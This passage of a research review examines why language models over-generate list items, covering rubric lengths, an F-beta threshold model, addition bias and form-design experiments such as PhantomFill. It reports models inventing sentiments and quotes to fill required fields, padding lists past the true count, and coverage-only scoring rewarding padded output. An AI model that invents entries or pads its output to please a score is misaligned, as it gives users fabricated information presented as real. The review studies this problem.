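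The researchers manually reviewed the most harmful items from this set and another, and judged more than 85% to be reasonable for their tasks. The human scores were also inconsistent, with correlations between raters of 0.35 on the easier tasks and 0.52 on the harder ones, so an item could pull the model away from the human average without being a bad item.

### Item counts in other fields

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, compared the length of expert rubrics with that of rubrics generated by five methods, across four collections of tasks. Two of the methods, OpenRubrics and QSRG, are small models trained to write rubrics, and they received only the request. The other three used a larger model, GPT-5.1, and also received sample answers and any reference material. The first was a coding agent that could choose its own procedure. The second, RRD, splits broad criteria into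 finer ones. The third, the researchers' own pipeline, adds missing criteria to a draft and then prunes it.

| Average number of criteria | Finance, consulting and physics | Finance and law | Health | Consumer advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 30.5 | 16.6 | 14.7 | 7.4 |
| OpenRubrics | 11.8 | 9.3 | 7.9 | 9.3 |
| QSRG | 22.1 | 20.3 | 19.9 | 19.5 |
| RRD | 26.0 | 25.4 | 23.4 | 26.7 |
| Coding agent | 33.9 | 28.4 | 24.1 | 24.3 |
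| Pipeline by Tkachenko and colleagues | 41.9 | 38.8 | 23.4 | 25.0 |

The experts' average number of criteria varies fourfold across kinds of task, while QSRG wrote about 20 for every kind. It therefore wrote 0.7 times as many as the experts in the first column and 2.6 times as many in the last. Its main fault is that it hardly adjusts the length of its lists to the task, and the same is true of RRD. The number of criteria also depends on how a method is implemented. On the requests in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, the trained OpenRubrics model wrote about seven criteria per request, less than half the 15.4 that Zhang and colleagues got with their OpenRubric prompt.

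The selection of tasks exaggerates the differences between the columns. Tkachenko and colleagues kept only tasks with at least ten expert criteria in the first three collections, which raised the expert averages there, but set no such minimum for consumer advice. The first column is also based on only 28 tasks.

The same study tested whether longer lists are better. For each task, the researchers ranked eight answers by their scores on the generated rubric and on the expert rubric, then calculated the rank correlation (1 for identical orders, 0 for no relation). Rubrics selected from five drafts averaged 20.6 criteria and a correlation of 0.364. Pooling all five drafts without removing anything gave 103.2 criteria and a correlation of 0.402. The pipeline reached 0.428 with 32.3 criteria, after dropping those that a weaker model's answers met more often than a stronger model's or that an evasive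 answer could satisfy.

Using more items worked better than using a single draft, but careful selection did better still with about a third of the pooled items. For consumer advice, where the experts wrote the fewest criteria, the pooled rubrics had 96 criteria and did no worse than the pipeline's 25. The extra items did little damage to the ranking there, though someone still had to check each answer against all of them.

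Removing duplicates proved difficult. Tkachenko and colleagues had language models flag repeated criteria over several runs. Deleting every criterion flagged in any run removed some distinct checks, while deleting only those flagged in every run left duplicates behind. Duplicate date fields on a loan form are easy to recognise, but two overlapping criteria for legal advice may each catch a different error.

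### Hazard analysis

In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding safety problems, engineers list the losses they want to prevent, the hazards that could cause them and the control actions that could be unsafe. Engineers have to spend time reviewing any extra entries, but a missing entry can leave a danger unaddressed.

*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) compared a model's decisions about which hazards could lead to which losses with expert examples in the STPA handbook, covering 75 hazard-loss pairs from five systems. F1 was between 88% and 100% for four of the systems. For the fifth, a radiation-therapy system, F1 was only 66.7%, although the model found every link in the handbook. These figures imply a precision of 50%, so half of the links it proposed were not in the handbook. The paper concludes that the model could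 also find links the experts had missed, so some of the extra links may be correct. When the tool generates unsafe control actions, the user sets their number in the prompt, so the length of that list doesn't show whether the model tends to over-generate.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) compared models from five vendors by running standard STPA on the same three hardware systems, and found that thoroughness varied more than threefold. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.8 analysed the paper's own tool. A program had set out 156 slots, one for each combination of controller, action and type of unsafe action. The model could mark a slot as not applicable but never did, so the analysis ended with 156 unsafe actions and 156 safety constraints. There is no expert count for comparison. Every slot may have deserved an entry, but a reviewer would have good reason to check.

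### Answers to hardware questions

Hu and colleagues compared whole answers instead of lists. They sampled 363 of 6,246 questions about hardware description languages, which engineers use to specify digital circuits. Each question came from the programming forum Stack Overflow and had an answer the questioner had accepted. One of four models (Qwen3.5, DeepSeek-V4, GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1) also answered each question, with no instructions beyond the question. Nineteen engineers with one to three years of experience assessed the pairs of answers.

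| Engineers' judgement | Accepted human answer | Model answer |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 4.4% | 65.7% |
| Verbose | 5.8% | 69.1% |
| Preferred for readability | 35.1% | 58.3% |

An answer was redundant if its core contained repeated, overlapping or off-topic material, usually several alternative solutions where the human expert had given one. An answer was verbose if it had unnecessary background, summaries or digressions. Redundancy was worst in answers to tasks that involved writing or debugging code, and less common in answers to conceptual questions.

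Despite the extra material, only 50.7% of the answers fully covered the accepted answer, while 41.3% covered part of it and 7.7% missed it altogether. The accepted answer is simply the one that satisfied the questioner, and another solution may work just as well, so Hu and colleagues treat the shortfall as disagreement with the human expert, not as proof of error.

The engineers could see which answers came from a model. Anyone who expected models to be wordy might have flagged those answers more readily, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But this bias alone is unlikely to explain a fifteenfold difference in redundancy, and the engineers still preferred most of the model answers for readability. Most questions were judged by only one engineer. A second person rechecked a subset and agreed 91.5% of the time.

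The readability result also shows that a verbose answer can be well organised and easy to follow. A developer who relied only on readers' preferences would often have chosen the model's answer.

### Cutting the extra material

Hu and colleagues then built a system to shorten the answers. It identifies the type of question, drafts an answer, and splits the draft into core solutions and surrounding text. Models in the roles of proposer, challenger and reflector debate which solutions to keep, for at most three rounds. Another step keeps, shortens or deletes each piece of surrounding text, using different rules for different types of question. In an answer that provides code, for example, it keeps design notes and deletes restatements of the question.

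The average number of core solutions fell from 4.00 in the models' ordinary answers to 2.51, and the surrounding text became 31% shorter. The average score from a language-model judge rose from 3.71 to 4.67 out of 5 for the core, and from 3.72 to 4.23 for the surrounding text. The judge's scores agreed closely with people's scores on 40 sampled answers, but Hu and colleagues acknowledge that such a judge may favour concise, well-structured text. They also did not run the code to check that it worked.

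With Qwen3.5, 97.4% of the pieces of surrounding text that the system deleted were absent from the accepted answer, and with DeepSeek-V4, 98.7% were. This is a weak test because the accepted answers contained little background, so almost any deletion would pass. In the shortened answers, coverage of the accepted core solutions rose from 43.2% to 48.1% for Qwen3.5 and from 56.5% to 59.4% for DeepSeek-V4. Deletion alone cannot increase coverage, so these gains must have another cause, such as the new way of drafting answers or noise in the matching.

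It can be hard to decide what is redundant. In one case, a draft answer to a question about a compile error contained two separate fixes and a block of code that combined them. The debate removed the code block because it added no new fix. The judge gave the result full marks, although an engineer in a hurry might have wanted the combined code most.

A single prompt asking the model to remove redundancy did less well. Its answers covered 37.5% of the accepted core for Qwen3.5 and 54.3% for DeepSeek-V4, less than the models' ordinary answers. The comparison somewhat favours the larger system, because the single prompt also told the model to keep a diverse set of solutions, and alternative solutions were the main form of redundancy the engineers had flagged.

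## Why adding an item can pay: a decision model and behavioural experiments

Anyone who shortens a checklist risks cutting something useful, because they seldom know for certain which items the user will need. A simple decision model shows how likely the user must be to need a doubtful item before it is worth including.

### When one more item is worth adding

Let p be the probability that the user wants an item, b the benefit of including it if so, and c the cost of including it if not. On average, adding the item pays if

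p × b > (1 − p) × c

or, rearranged, if p > c / (b + c).

If a missed step in an emergency checklist does twenty times as much harm as an unnecessary one, b is twenty times c and the threshold is 1/21, or about 0.05. On a public form where an unneeded question does as much harm as a useful one does good, the threshold is 0.5. An item with a 0.2 probability of being useful therefore belongs on the checklist but not on the form.

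If a measure scores only coverage, c is zero and so is the threshold. Any item with some chance of earning credit is then worth adding, even an unlikely one such as an emergency contact for a borrowed projector. The same is true of a rubric that only checks whether items are present, both when it grades an answer and when it supplies a training reward.

The value of p depends on what the list already contains. "Expected return date" is a likely field on an empty loan form, but its p falls to nearly zero once the form has a "Date due back" field.

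### The rule under F-beta

The F-beta score does penalise unwanted items, and it has a threshold of its own. Take a pool of candidate items, each with its own p. The sum of p over the whole pool is M, the expected number of wanted items. The sum over the K items on the list is S, the expected number of wanted items that the list contains. Precision is then roughly S/K and coverage roughly S/M, which gives

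F_β ≈ (1 + β²) × S / (β²M + K)

One more item adds p to S and 1 to K, and leaves M unchanged. The score rises if

(S + p) / (β²M + K + 1) > S / (β²M + K)

Multiplying out leaves p > S / (β²M + K). The right-hand side is the current score divided by 1 + β², so the rule is to add the item if

p > F_β / (1 + β²)

Suppose that, of sixteen candidates, four have p = 0.9, four have p = 0.5 and eight have p = 0.2. The expected number of wanted items is 3.6 + 2.0 + 1.6 = 7.2.

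| List | Expected wanted items | Coverage | Precision | F0.5 | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 4 | 3.6 | 0.50 | 0.90 | **0.78** | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| First 8 | 5.6 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.71 | **0.74** | 0.76 |
| All 16 | 7.2 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.62 | **0.80** |

The best list has four items under F0.5, eight under F1 and sixteen under F2, although the probabilities are the same in every column. With eight items on the list, the items with probability 0.2 fall below the F1 threshold of 0.74/2 = 0.37 but above the F2 threshold of 0.76/5 = 0.15, so they are left out under F1 and added under F2. On average, more than half of the items on the sixteen-item list are unwanted, but it is still the best list under F2.

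The list with the best F1 score is the one a writer would choose if the benefit of including a wanted item were about 1.7 times the harm of including an unwanted one. For F2, the ratio is about 5.

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that the rule for F1 is to include an item if p, the probability that the user wants it, is at least half the best achievable score. Their proof requires calibrated probabilities, so the user must want one in five of the items rated 0.2. Chzhen (2019), in *Optimal rates for F-score binary classification*, extended the result to every β. Because no F-beta score exceeds 1, the threshold cannot exceed 1/(1 + β²), which is 0.5 for F1 and 0.2 for F2. At β = 5 the limit would be 1/26, so any item with at least a 4% chance of being wanted would be worth adding.

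The derivation divides one expected count by another, which is not quite the same as averaging the score over all possible outcomes. Chzhen warns that the two can differ noticeably on small samples, but in this example, if the items are independent, the average F1 of each list is within 0.01 of the figure in the table.

### How the threshold depends on the other items

With fixed benefits and penalties, a writer can judge each item separately. Under F1, the threshold for including an item depends on the other items in the pool, as Lipton and colleagues point out. An item with p = 0.1 is worth including if it is the most probable one available. If the pool is large and every other item has p = 0.5, the best F1 is about 2/3, and the same item would need a p above 1/3.

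Poor knowledge also favours long lists. Suppose a model cannot tell the sixteen candidates apart, so that each has p = 0.45. The expected number of wanted items is still 7.2, but lists of four, eight and sixteen items now have F1 scores of 0.32, 0.47 and 0.62. Listing all sixteen is now the best policy, even though F1 penalises excess items. Lipton and colleagues proved that listing everything is always best under F1 when every item has the same probability, however low. In a study of tagging medical articles with 26,853 possible labels, they also found that if a program loses the clues that predict a rare label, the cut-off with the best average F1 across labels makes the program assign that label often, which they consider far from desirable.

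*Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that any score that ranks items in the correct order of probability can achieve the best possible F-beta with the right cut-off. On an illustrative data set in *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015), adjusting one classifier's default cut-off raised its F1 from 58.0% to 67.5%, the maximum for that data, without changing how it ranked the examples.

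A language model does not do this calculation as it writes, but training on a score may push its lists towards the length that earns the highest score. A model can therefore produce an over-long list even when it is good at identifying what the user needs.

### Addition bias in people

Models may also add items for reasons unrelated to scoring. One possible reason is addition bias, the tendency to change something by adding to it when removing something would work as well or better. *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (Adams, Converse and colleagues, 2021) describes this bias in people and reports eight experiments. In one task, participants had to make a grid pattern symmetrical, and 73 of 94 added squares while 18 removed them, according to Science News' *People add by default even when subtraction makes more sense*.

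In another experiment, a Lego roof rested on a single block above a figurine, and participants had to make it stable. The simplest solution was to remove the block and let the roof sit on the wide pillar beneath. Each piece they added cost them ten cents, yet only 40 of 98 people removed the block. When the instructions also mentioned that removing pieces was free, 60 of 99 removed it. Adams and colleagues conclude that people often don't think of removing things. The reminder may also have helped by making it clear that removal didn't cost money.

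Later studies mostly support the finding that people overlook subtractive changes. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*, reports a 2022 replication in which participants produced 1,155 additive ideas and 297 subtractive ones. Juvrud, Myers and Nyström (2024) only partly confirmed the original results in *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task*, and found that children aged nine and ten overlooked removal more often than adults did.

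Some of the effect may come from the materials. *More Instructions Make Fewer Subtractions* points out that the figurine drew attention to the front of the Lego tower, where adding a block was the only possible change.

### Addition bias in models

In *More is More*, Santagata and De Nobili (2024) gave similar tasks to language models and collected hundreds of answers to each. The table shows how often three of the models added something.

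| Task | What counts | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn "abb" into a palindrome by adding or removing one letter | Adds a letter | 99.5% | 100% | 97.9% |
| Make Lego towers of five and four bricks equal | Adds a brick | 76.4% | 100% | 1.9% |
| Change a sandwich recipe that includes banana | Adds an ingredient | 63.5% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Improve a soup with 5 ingredients | Only adds | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
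| Improve a soup with 50 ingredients | Only adds | 27.5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Improve its own summary of a text | Makes it longer | 1.6% | 40.8% | Not reported |

The bias is strong in some tasks and missing or reversed in others. Llama 3.1 almost always removed the Lego brick. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually shortened their summaries, while Mistral 7B, a smaller model, lengthened its own summaries 59.4% of the time and other people's 75.1%.

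Few of these results concern excessive output. "abba" is as valid a palindrome as "bb", and adding a brick levels the towers as well as removing one does. Nearly all of GPT-3.5 Turbo's additions to the banana sandwich recipe came with a removal, so the recipe may not have become longer.

The soup task is the closest to a checklist because its answers change the number of items on a list. But a soup of broth, carrots, peas, garlic and seasoning could reasonably take another ingredient. With fifty ingredients, 86.8% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers and 71.1% of Llama 3.1's both added and removed something. Santagata and De Nobili sorted the answers by type but did not measure whether the ingredient lists grew.

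Uhler, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction*, asked people and two OpenAI models to make a small grid symmetrical or to edit a summary of a news article. GPT-4 used addition in 70.7% of its answers, compared with 57.0% for people. In a second study, the figures were 96.2% for GPT-4o and 54.2% for people.

Uhler and colleagues also varied how much effort each solution took. In one version of the grid task, removing filled squares was the shortest way to make the grid symmetrical. In one version of the summary task, participants had to cut at least six words or add at least eighteen. The figures are the percentages of answers in which participants added something.

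| Task | People, equal effort | People, removal easier | Model, equal effort | Model, removal easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, GPT-4 study | 65.7 | 29.2 | 54.1 | 69.4 |
| Summary, GPT-4 study | 57.5 | 39.3 | 77.7 | 90.6 |
| Grid, GPT-4o study | 69.1 | 40.3 | 95.6 | 96.3 |
| Summary, GPT-4o study | 62.5 | 49.6 | 98.9 | 94.1 |

People added less often when adding took more effort, as the decision model predicts. Under the same change, GPT-4 added more often and GPT-4o hardly changed. However, the models may have misunderstood the tasks. GPT-4 made the grid symmetrical in fewer than 4% of its answers, and GPT-4o obeyed the word limits in fewer than 9%. Such errors do not entirely explain the preference for adding, since 95.2% of the grids that GPT-4o drew correctly had more filled squares than the original, compared with 46.7% of people's correct solutions.

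The wording of the request also had an effect. GPT-4 lengthened 76.5% of summaries when told to "edit" them and 96.5% when told to "improve" them. In the second study, the share rose from 48.3% to 62.7% for people and from 93.3% to 99.6% for GPT-4o when the request said "improve" instead of "change". A user who asks a model to improve a form may therefore get a longer one than a user who asks for changes, although neither study tested forms.

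These summary results seem to contradict those of Santagata and De Nobili, whose larger models usually made summaries shorter. The difference may be due to the starting text. Uhler and colleagues supplied a summary of about 76 words, while Santagata and De Nobili used summaries that the models had written themselves from a long encyclopedia introduction. The soup results also suggest that models add less when they start with a lot.

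Models could pick up the bias from their training text. *More is better* (2023) found that English words for adding have more positive connotations than words for removing, and that GPT-3 is also biased towards addition. Uhler and colleagues caution that similar outputs from people and models do not prove that a similar process produced them.

All the models in these experiments, including those in the 2026 paper, date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages do not describe current systems. The tasks also involve changing something that already exists, so the results are much more relevant to how a model revises a checklist than to how many items it writes from scratch.

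### Verbosity compensation

*Verbosity ≠ Veracity* reports that language models, like people, tend to talk around a question when they are unsure of the answer, and calls this verbosity compensation. The researchers gave fourteen models questions from five data sets and told them to answer as concisely as possible, with a single phrase if they could. Every correct answer was at most three tokens long, so the researchers counted anything longer as verbose. Llama 3 70B was verbose in 13.6% of its answers, GPT-4o in 29.4%, and Mistral 7B in more than half.

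Verbose answers usually scored worse than concise ones. On average across the models and data sets, they contained 12 percentage points less of the correct answer's wording, even though extra words can only help on this measure. Exceptions included Claude 3 Haiku, whose verbose answers scored 9 points higher than its concise ones on one data set.

The researchers measured uncertainty in four models, for example by how improbable a model's own tokens were, and found that it rose with answer length in all four. They suggest that the first token explains this link. When a model is confident, an informative token such as the first digit of the answer stands out. When it is uncertain, the probabilities are flatter, and the decoding procedure may pick a safe opening such as a repetition of the question. That opening can't grammatically end the sentence, so more words have to follow.

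This evidence is a correlation, and hard or badly worded questions could in principle cause both the uncertainty and the extra words. Another result from the study is evidence against question wording as the main cause. The researchers gave each question to Mistral 7B and, if its answer was verbose, to GPT-4o. The frequencies they report imply that GPT-4o was verbose on about 30% of the questions passed to it, almost exactly its rate on all questions. Verbosity therefore depended largely on the particular model. That model's own uncertainty could explain this, but so could its style.

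The YapBench results give mixed support to the uncertainty explanation. GPT-5's long replies to ambiguous inputs, which Borisov and colleagues call "vacuum-filling", fit it, though being unsure what a user wants differs from being unsure of the answer. GPT-4o's wordiness on one-line commands fits it less well, because a command that counts the lines of a file leaves little to be unsure of.

Most verbosity compensation affects wording rather than the number of items. The study sorted wordy, imperfect answers into five types: vague answers, repeated questions, extra detail, extra formatting and enumeration. Only enumeration adds items. One model, asked what costumes some teenagers had to wear, answered "Pig, donkey, rabbit" when the correct answer was bunny costumes. Enumeration made up 47.6% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's wordy, imperfect answers to questions about research papers, but on a general-knowledge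 set its wordy answers mostly repeated the question.

If the score is coverage, a model that is unsure of the answer can expect to score higher by listing several possibilities. Suppose it gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Naming only the first has a 40% chance of including the right answer, and naming all three has a 90% chance. But the reader of the longer list still does not know which answer is correct.

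### Imitation of long examples

Models may also write at length because their training examples were long. In a small demonstration from mathematics, *REL* (2024) fine-tuned models (trained existing models further) on detailed solutions in which people had written out their working. For comparison, it used the direct step-by-step solutions that usually accompany the same kind of competition problem.

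One to ten of the detailed examples were enough to make the models' solutions more verbose, with more intermediate steps, but brainstorming and backtracking appeared only after 50 to 100.

The extra length may not have been excessive, however. GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose by 7.8% as the number of detailed examples went from 10 to 100, while the direct solutions brought almost no gain. The researchers also based their finding about verbosity on reading the solutions, not on a count, and it concerns wording and reasoning steps.

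Imitation could affect item counts in the same way. If most of the loan forms in a model's training data had fourteen fields, the model would learn that a sixth field usually follows the fifth. To test this, researchers could fine-tune two copies of a model on the same requests, one with short expert checklists and the other with padded versions. They could then count the items each copy writes for new requests.

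## Experiments on form design: required fields, minimum counts and ways to leave a field empty

A form can add to over-generation if it requires a value that the source does not contain. In the loan example, the borrower's email gave no emergency contact, and the required field offered no way to indicate that. Usman's *PhantomFill* benchmark, published in July 2026, measures how often models invent content in such cases and how much the form's format affects the rate.

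### One unanswerable question in three formats

The main test uses forty synthetic social-media posts. Each shows engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but no text from any reply. The model has to describe how people are reacting, and the only truthful answer is that there is no evidence. Usman kept the post and the question the same and changed only the format of the answer:

1. Prose of two to four sentences, in which the model can simply say that it has no reply data.
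2. A JSON schema with escape values. Closed choices include "insufficient_evidence", and text fields and lists accept null.
3. A JSON schema of required fields without escape values. The model must pick a sentiment from a fixed set, list a minimum number of themes and give a representative reaction.

A program scored the JSON answers by checking for concrete values in fields that nobody could answer. A language model scored the prose, and a second judge agreed with it 93% of the time. The table shows the percentage of trials with invented content. Each model had 40 trials per format, except Claude Opus 4.8, which had 53 in each of the two JSON formats.

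| Model | Prose | Escape values | Required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B (each) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
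| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |

The first nine models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. The other four are commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

The effect of the format is clearest in GPT-5.5. It invented content in one of forty prose answers, in none of the records with escape values, and in all forty records with required fields. With required fields, it reported that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had not been given. The 95% intervals are 0–13% for prose and 91–100% for required fields, so forty trials are enough to establish a difference this large.

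Ten of the thirteen models reached a 100% invention rate with required fields, partly because the design counts any permitted sentiment as an invention. A model could score below 100% only by breaking the format. The form could also raise the rate only slightly for Claude Sonnet and seven of the nine open-weight models, which had already invented reactions in at least 88% of their prose answers.

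The results with escape values are more informative, because those values made a truthful and valid record possible. GPT-5.5 used them every time and Claude Opus nearly every time, but the open-weight models still invented content in 60% to 100% of trials. Gemma 4 26B was the only one of the nine whose rate of invention fell noticeably from its prose level. Claude Haiku did worse with escape values, inventing content in 58% of records. When the form had none, it explained in all 40 trials, in prose, why it could not fill in the fields.

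### Which fields leave room for a caveat

A second test used twenty customer-support tickets for phone calls that nobody transcribed. GPT-5.5 again invented content in 0%, 0% and 100% of trials across the three formats. Usman broke down the model's required-field results by field type.

| Required field | Type | Trials with invented content |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's sentiment | Closed choice | 20 of 20 |
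| Main complaints | List with a minimum count | 3 of 20 |
| Representative quote | Free text | 0 of 20 |

The text field let GPT-5.5 write "no quote available". The sentiment field accepted only a fixed set of moods, so the model called the customer "frustrated" based on details such as a high priority and three earlier contacts. Usman concludes that invented answers occur mostly in closed choices and in lists with a minimum count, since neither allows a caveat. The evidence is much stronger for closed choices. Only three of the twenty complaint lists contained inventions, perhaps because a model can write a disclaimer as one of the entries in a text list.

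The three Claude models invented nothing about these customers in any format, even though Sonnet had described imaginary crowds in 90% of its records with required fields. Results on one kind of form may therefore poorly predict results on another. When the tickets included a transcript, all four commercial models filled in every required field correctly, so they were not simply refusing to use the form.

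### Enforced schemas, instructions and broken formats

Usman also ran five open-weight models with constrained decoding so that they could not refuse in prose. Without escape values, the models invented content in 98% to 100% of trials. With escape values, they invented content in every trial, although the honest entry was always available as the next token.

In about 200 of these trials, the models never used an escape value for the sentiment, the themes or the representative reaction. They used it twelve times for a fourth field, the level of controversy. In a typical one of those twelve records, the model gave a positive sentiment, three themes and an invented reaction, but marked the controversy level as lacking evidence.

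Explicitly telling models not to infer sentiment, and to state when they had no reaction data, did not reliably help either. In an earlier version of the task, this instruction cut inventions in prose from 39% to 4%, but with required fields it changed nothing for GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B or the two Gemma models. Only Phi-4 improved, going from 100% to 0% by filling the record with nulls, which were not an option in the schema. This comparison used only ten trials per model.

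When fields were required, the models that avoided inventing content mostly did so by breaking the format. Claude Haiku wrote prose in all forty trials on the social-media posts, and Claude Opus broke the format in 39 of 53. Software that requires a valid record would treat such an answer as a failure. On the support tickets, Opus returned a small JSON record it had designed itself, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. That still breaks the original schema, but a program could read it.

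*PhantomFill* has one author and uses synthetic English inputs on two subjects. Usman ran the commercial models through their vendors' command-line tools, which may add instructions that users cannot see. He expects medical records and incident reports to give similar results but did not test them. *HammerBench* (2024), a benchmark of requests to phone assistants, offers some independent support, since models invented many more values when requests lacked details than when they were complete.

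### Minimum counts

A document often contains some of the items a form asks for, but fewer than it requires. Barali and Paudel tested this case with 558 real documents, including emails, receipts, job advertisements and medical case reports, after checking how many true items each one contained. They preregistered their analysis plan and ran eight open-weight models with 0.8 to 32 billion parameters. The table covers requests for three or five items from documents that contained fewer.

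| What the prompt or schema specified | Lists longer than the true count |
|---|---|
| Minimum shown, plus a line saying that fewer is fine | 31.0% |
| No count | 34.5% |
| Maximum shown | 35.7% |
| "Up to" the number, in the prompt | 42.7% |
| "Exactly" the number, in the prompt | 50.9% |
| Minimum enforced, with "N/A" allowed | 51.0% |
| Minimum shown | 55.4% |
| Minimum enforced | 90.1% |

When the schema showed a minimum count, 55.4% of the lists were too long. More than a third were too long without one, so showing the minimum accounts for about 21 percentage points. On documents that already held enough items, a minimum did not lengthen the lists, which means the models were filling empty slots, not just reacting to a number in the schema.

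Barali and Paudel count padding as the failure because a padded list contains wrong entries even though it passes every format check, whereas a short list is still correct.

When a minimum was shown, most of the extra entries came from the document but were the wrong kind of item, such as the sign-off "Thanks, Alan", and about 30% were invented. A program that checked whether each entry occurred in the document would have accepted almost half of them. Turning on reasoning before answering raised the share of over-long lists from Qwen3.5-9B under a shown minimum from 43–47% to 81–83%. In most of its padded outputs, the reasoning text included a remark that the document had too few items.

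The escape value worked better here than in Usman's tests, cutting the share of over-long lists under an enforced minimum from 90.1% to 51.0%. The two smallest models barely used it and still padded 90% and 83% of their lists, which implies an average of about 39% for the other six. This fits Usman's finding that small models ignore escape values. Size cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Claude Sonnet mostly ignored them too.

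Minimum counts of three or five are rare in practice. Barali and Paudel found that 7.7% of 9,542 real schemas had a minimum of one or more, and only 0.3% had a minimum of two or more. A minimum of one can still do harm when a document has nothing to report. Models given such documents produced at least one entry 34.9% of the time with no minimum, 42.3% with a minimum of one shown and 82.4% with it enforced.

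Across all documents, enforcing a minimum count raised coverage from 0.83 to 0.91, while precision fell from 0.39 to 0.35. That may be a good trade-off for an emergency checklist.

### Maximums and stated counts

In the table above, showing a maximum had almost no effect on the share of lists that ran past the true count, partly because the maximum was higher than the true count in all of those documents. For example, a limit of three cannot stop a model from listing two requests when an email contains one. Showing a maximum also increased the share of true items that models missed, from 17.0% to 20.9%.

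A cap removes more when lists are very long. Qian (2026), in *From Unreliable to Usable*, asked models to extract software vulnerabilities from reports of cyberattacks. The reference lists named at most two main vulnerabilities per report, but one model returned about fifteen. For another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a hard cap of three raised precision from 0.060 to 0.381. F1 averaged over reports rose only from 0.219 to 0.226, so the cap shortened the lists without making the model much better at choosing what to include.

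Most of the extra entries in Qian's study were real names from the wrong context, such as vulnerabilities that a report mentioned only as background. Qian estimated that, across all types of entry, background mentions made up 65.6% of the errors and unsupported entries 1.2%. Asking for only the main entities helped with one type, the groups behind the attacks, where F1 rose by 0.111 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 0.167 for GLM-5.3-Flash. It did little for vulnerabilities.

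Stating the right number does not work for every model either. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models 123 passages by learners of English and stated an error count for each. Raising the stated count from two below the true count to two above it made the GPT and Claude models report 3.3 to 3.7 more errors, close to the full difference of four. The two Gemini models' counts changed by about 0.2 or less, and they reported too few errors whatever the stated count.

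In one case, GPT-4o was given a passage with four errors and a prompt that claimed there were six. It made one valid correction and five unsupported ones, including four for nonexistent spaces before punctuation. Even a correct count did little to improve the quality of the corrections. GPT-5.4 reported an average of 7.3 errors too many when given no count and only 0.15 too many when given the true count, but its score for identifying the right edits stayed at 0.20.

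### Optional arguments in function calls

Models also fill in forms when they operate software. A function call has named blanks, called arguments, many of them optional. The evidence is mixed on whether models fill in most of the optional arguments, as they would if they filled in whatever a form offered.

In *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026) had models write requests to online services such as Slack and Google Calendar, with and without documentation listing the parameters a request could take. When the model had to work out the whole request, the documentation more than doubled average correctness. When the prompt already specified the right operation, the documentation reduced correctness by 3%, because the list led models to add parameters that the task did not need.

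Enforcing the service's rules during decoding eliminated illegal arguments, but such rules cannot block unnecessary arguments that are legal. When the operation was given, enforcement alone raised average correctness by 143%, while enforcement combined with the documentation raised it by 111%.

Other studies found the opposite fault, with models leaving out fields they should fill. *ToolScan* (2024) found that models tended to ignore optional arguments, such as sorting and result limits, and keep the defaults. In *Extending FunctionGemma for Practical On-Device Mobile Function Calling* (2026), a small phone model often left out optional yes-or-no settings, although the resulting action was usually still correct. Required fields can also go missing. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), models produced between 85.3% and 99.6% of the expected fields. Making a field optional therefore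 means that a model does not have to invent a value, but it may also leave the field out when it should fill it.

### A form that produced too few labels

Choo and Hong (2026), in *Modulating Multi-Label Tendency in Zero-Shot LLM Coding*, found on a larger scale that models under-used an optional field. Two models sorted 1,441 comments from users of a clinical decision-support system in 166 South Korean hospitals. They assigned each comment to one of seven domains, such as technology or organization, and could add a second domain or answer "NONE". A comment that asks for mobile access and complains about an uncooperative IT team belongs in two domains, but the models often recorded only the first.

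Choo and Hong suspected that the order of the fields was responsible. The standard form asked for the main domain and then the second, where the model could easily finish by answering "NONE". They changed the form so that the model first listed every relevant domain and then chose the main one. They also tried adding instructions to look for words that link two themes and to go through all seven domains before deciding.

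| Form | Single-label answers, Magistral | Single-label answers, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.0% | 54.1% |
| Standard, with added instructions | 79.8% | 22.6% |
| Listing first | 39.9% | 0.6% |
| Listing first, with added instructions | 19.1% | 0.0% |

Changing the form had a larger effect than changing the instructions, but the listing-first prompt also set a low threshold for including a domain, a relevance of 2 out of 10, which would lengthen lists by itself.

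The listing-first form probably led Qwen3 to add too many second domains. In a preliminary check of 150 comments, human annotators judged that between 16.7% and 41.3% concerned a single domain. Magistral's results with the form fall within that range, but Qwen3 gave almost every comment a second domain. For example, it added the domain for the system's value to a comment that said only "XAI" (explainable AI). Choo and Hong did not measure how many of the added labels were correct for either model.

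Their standard form had an escape value, "NONE", which the models overused, while Usman's open-weight models hardly used the one they were given. Whether an escape value helps depends on the model and on where it appears in the form.

### What a designer can change

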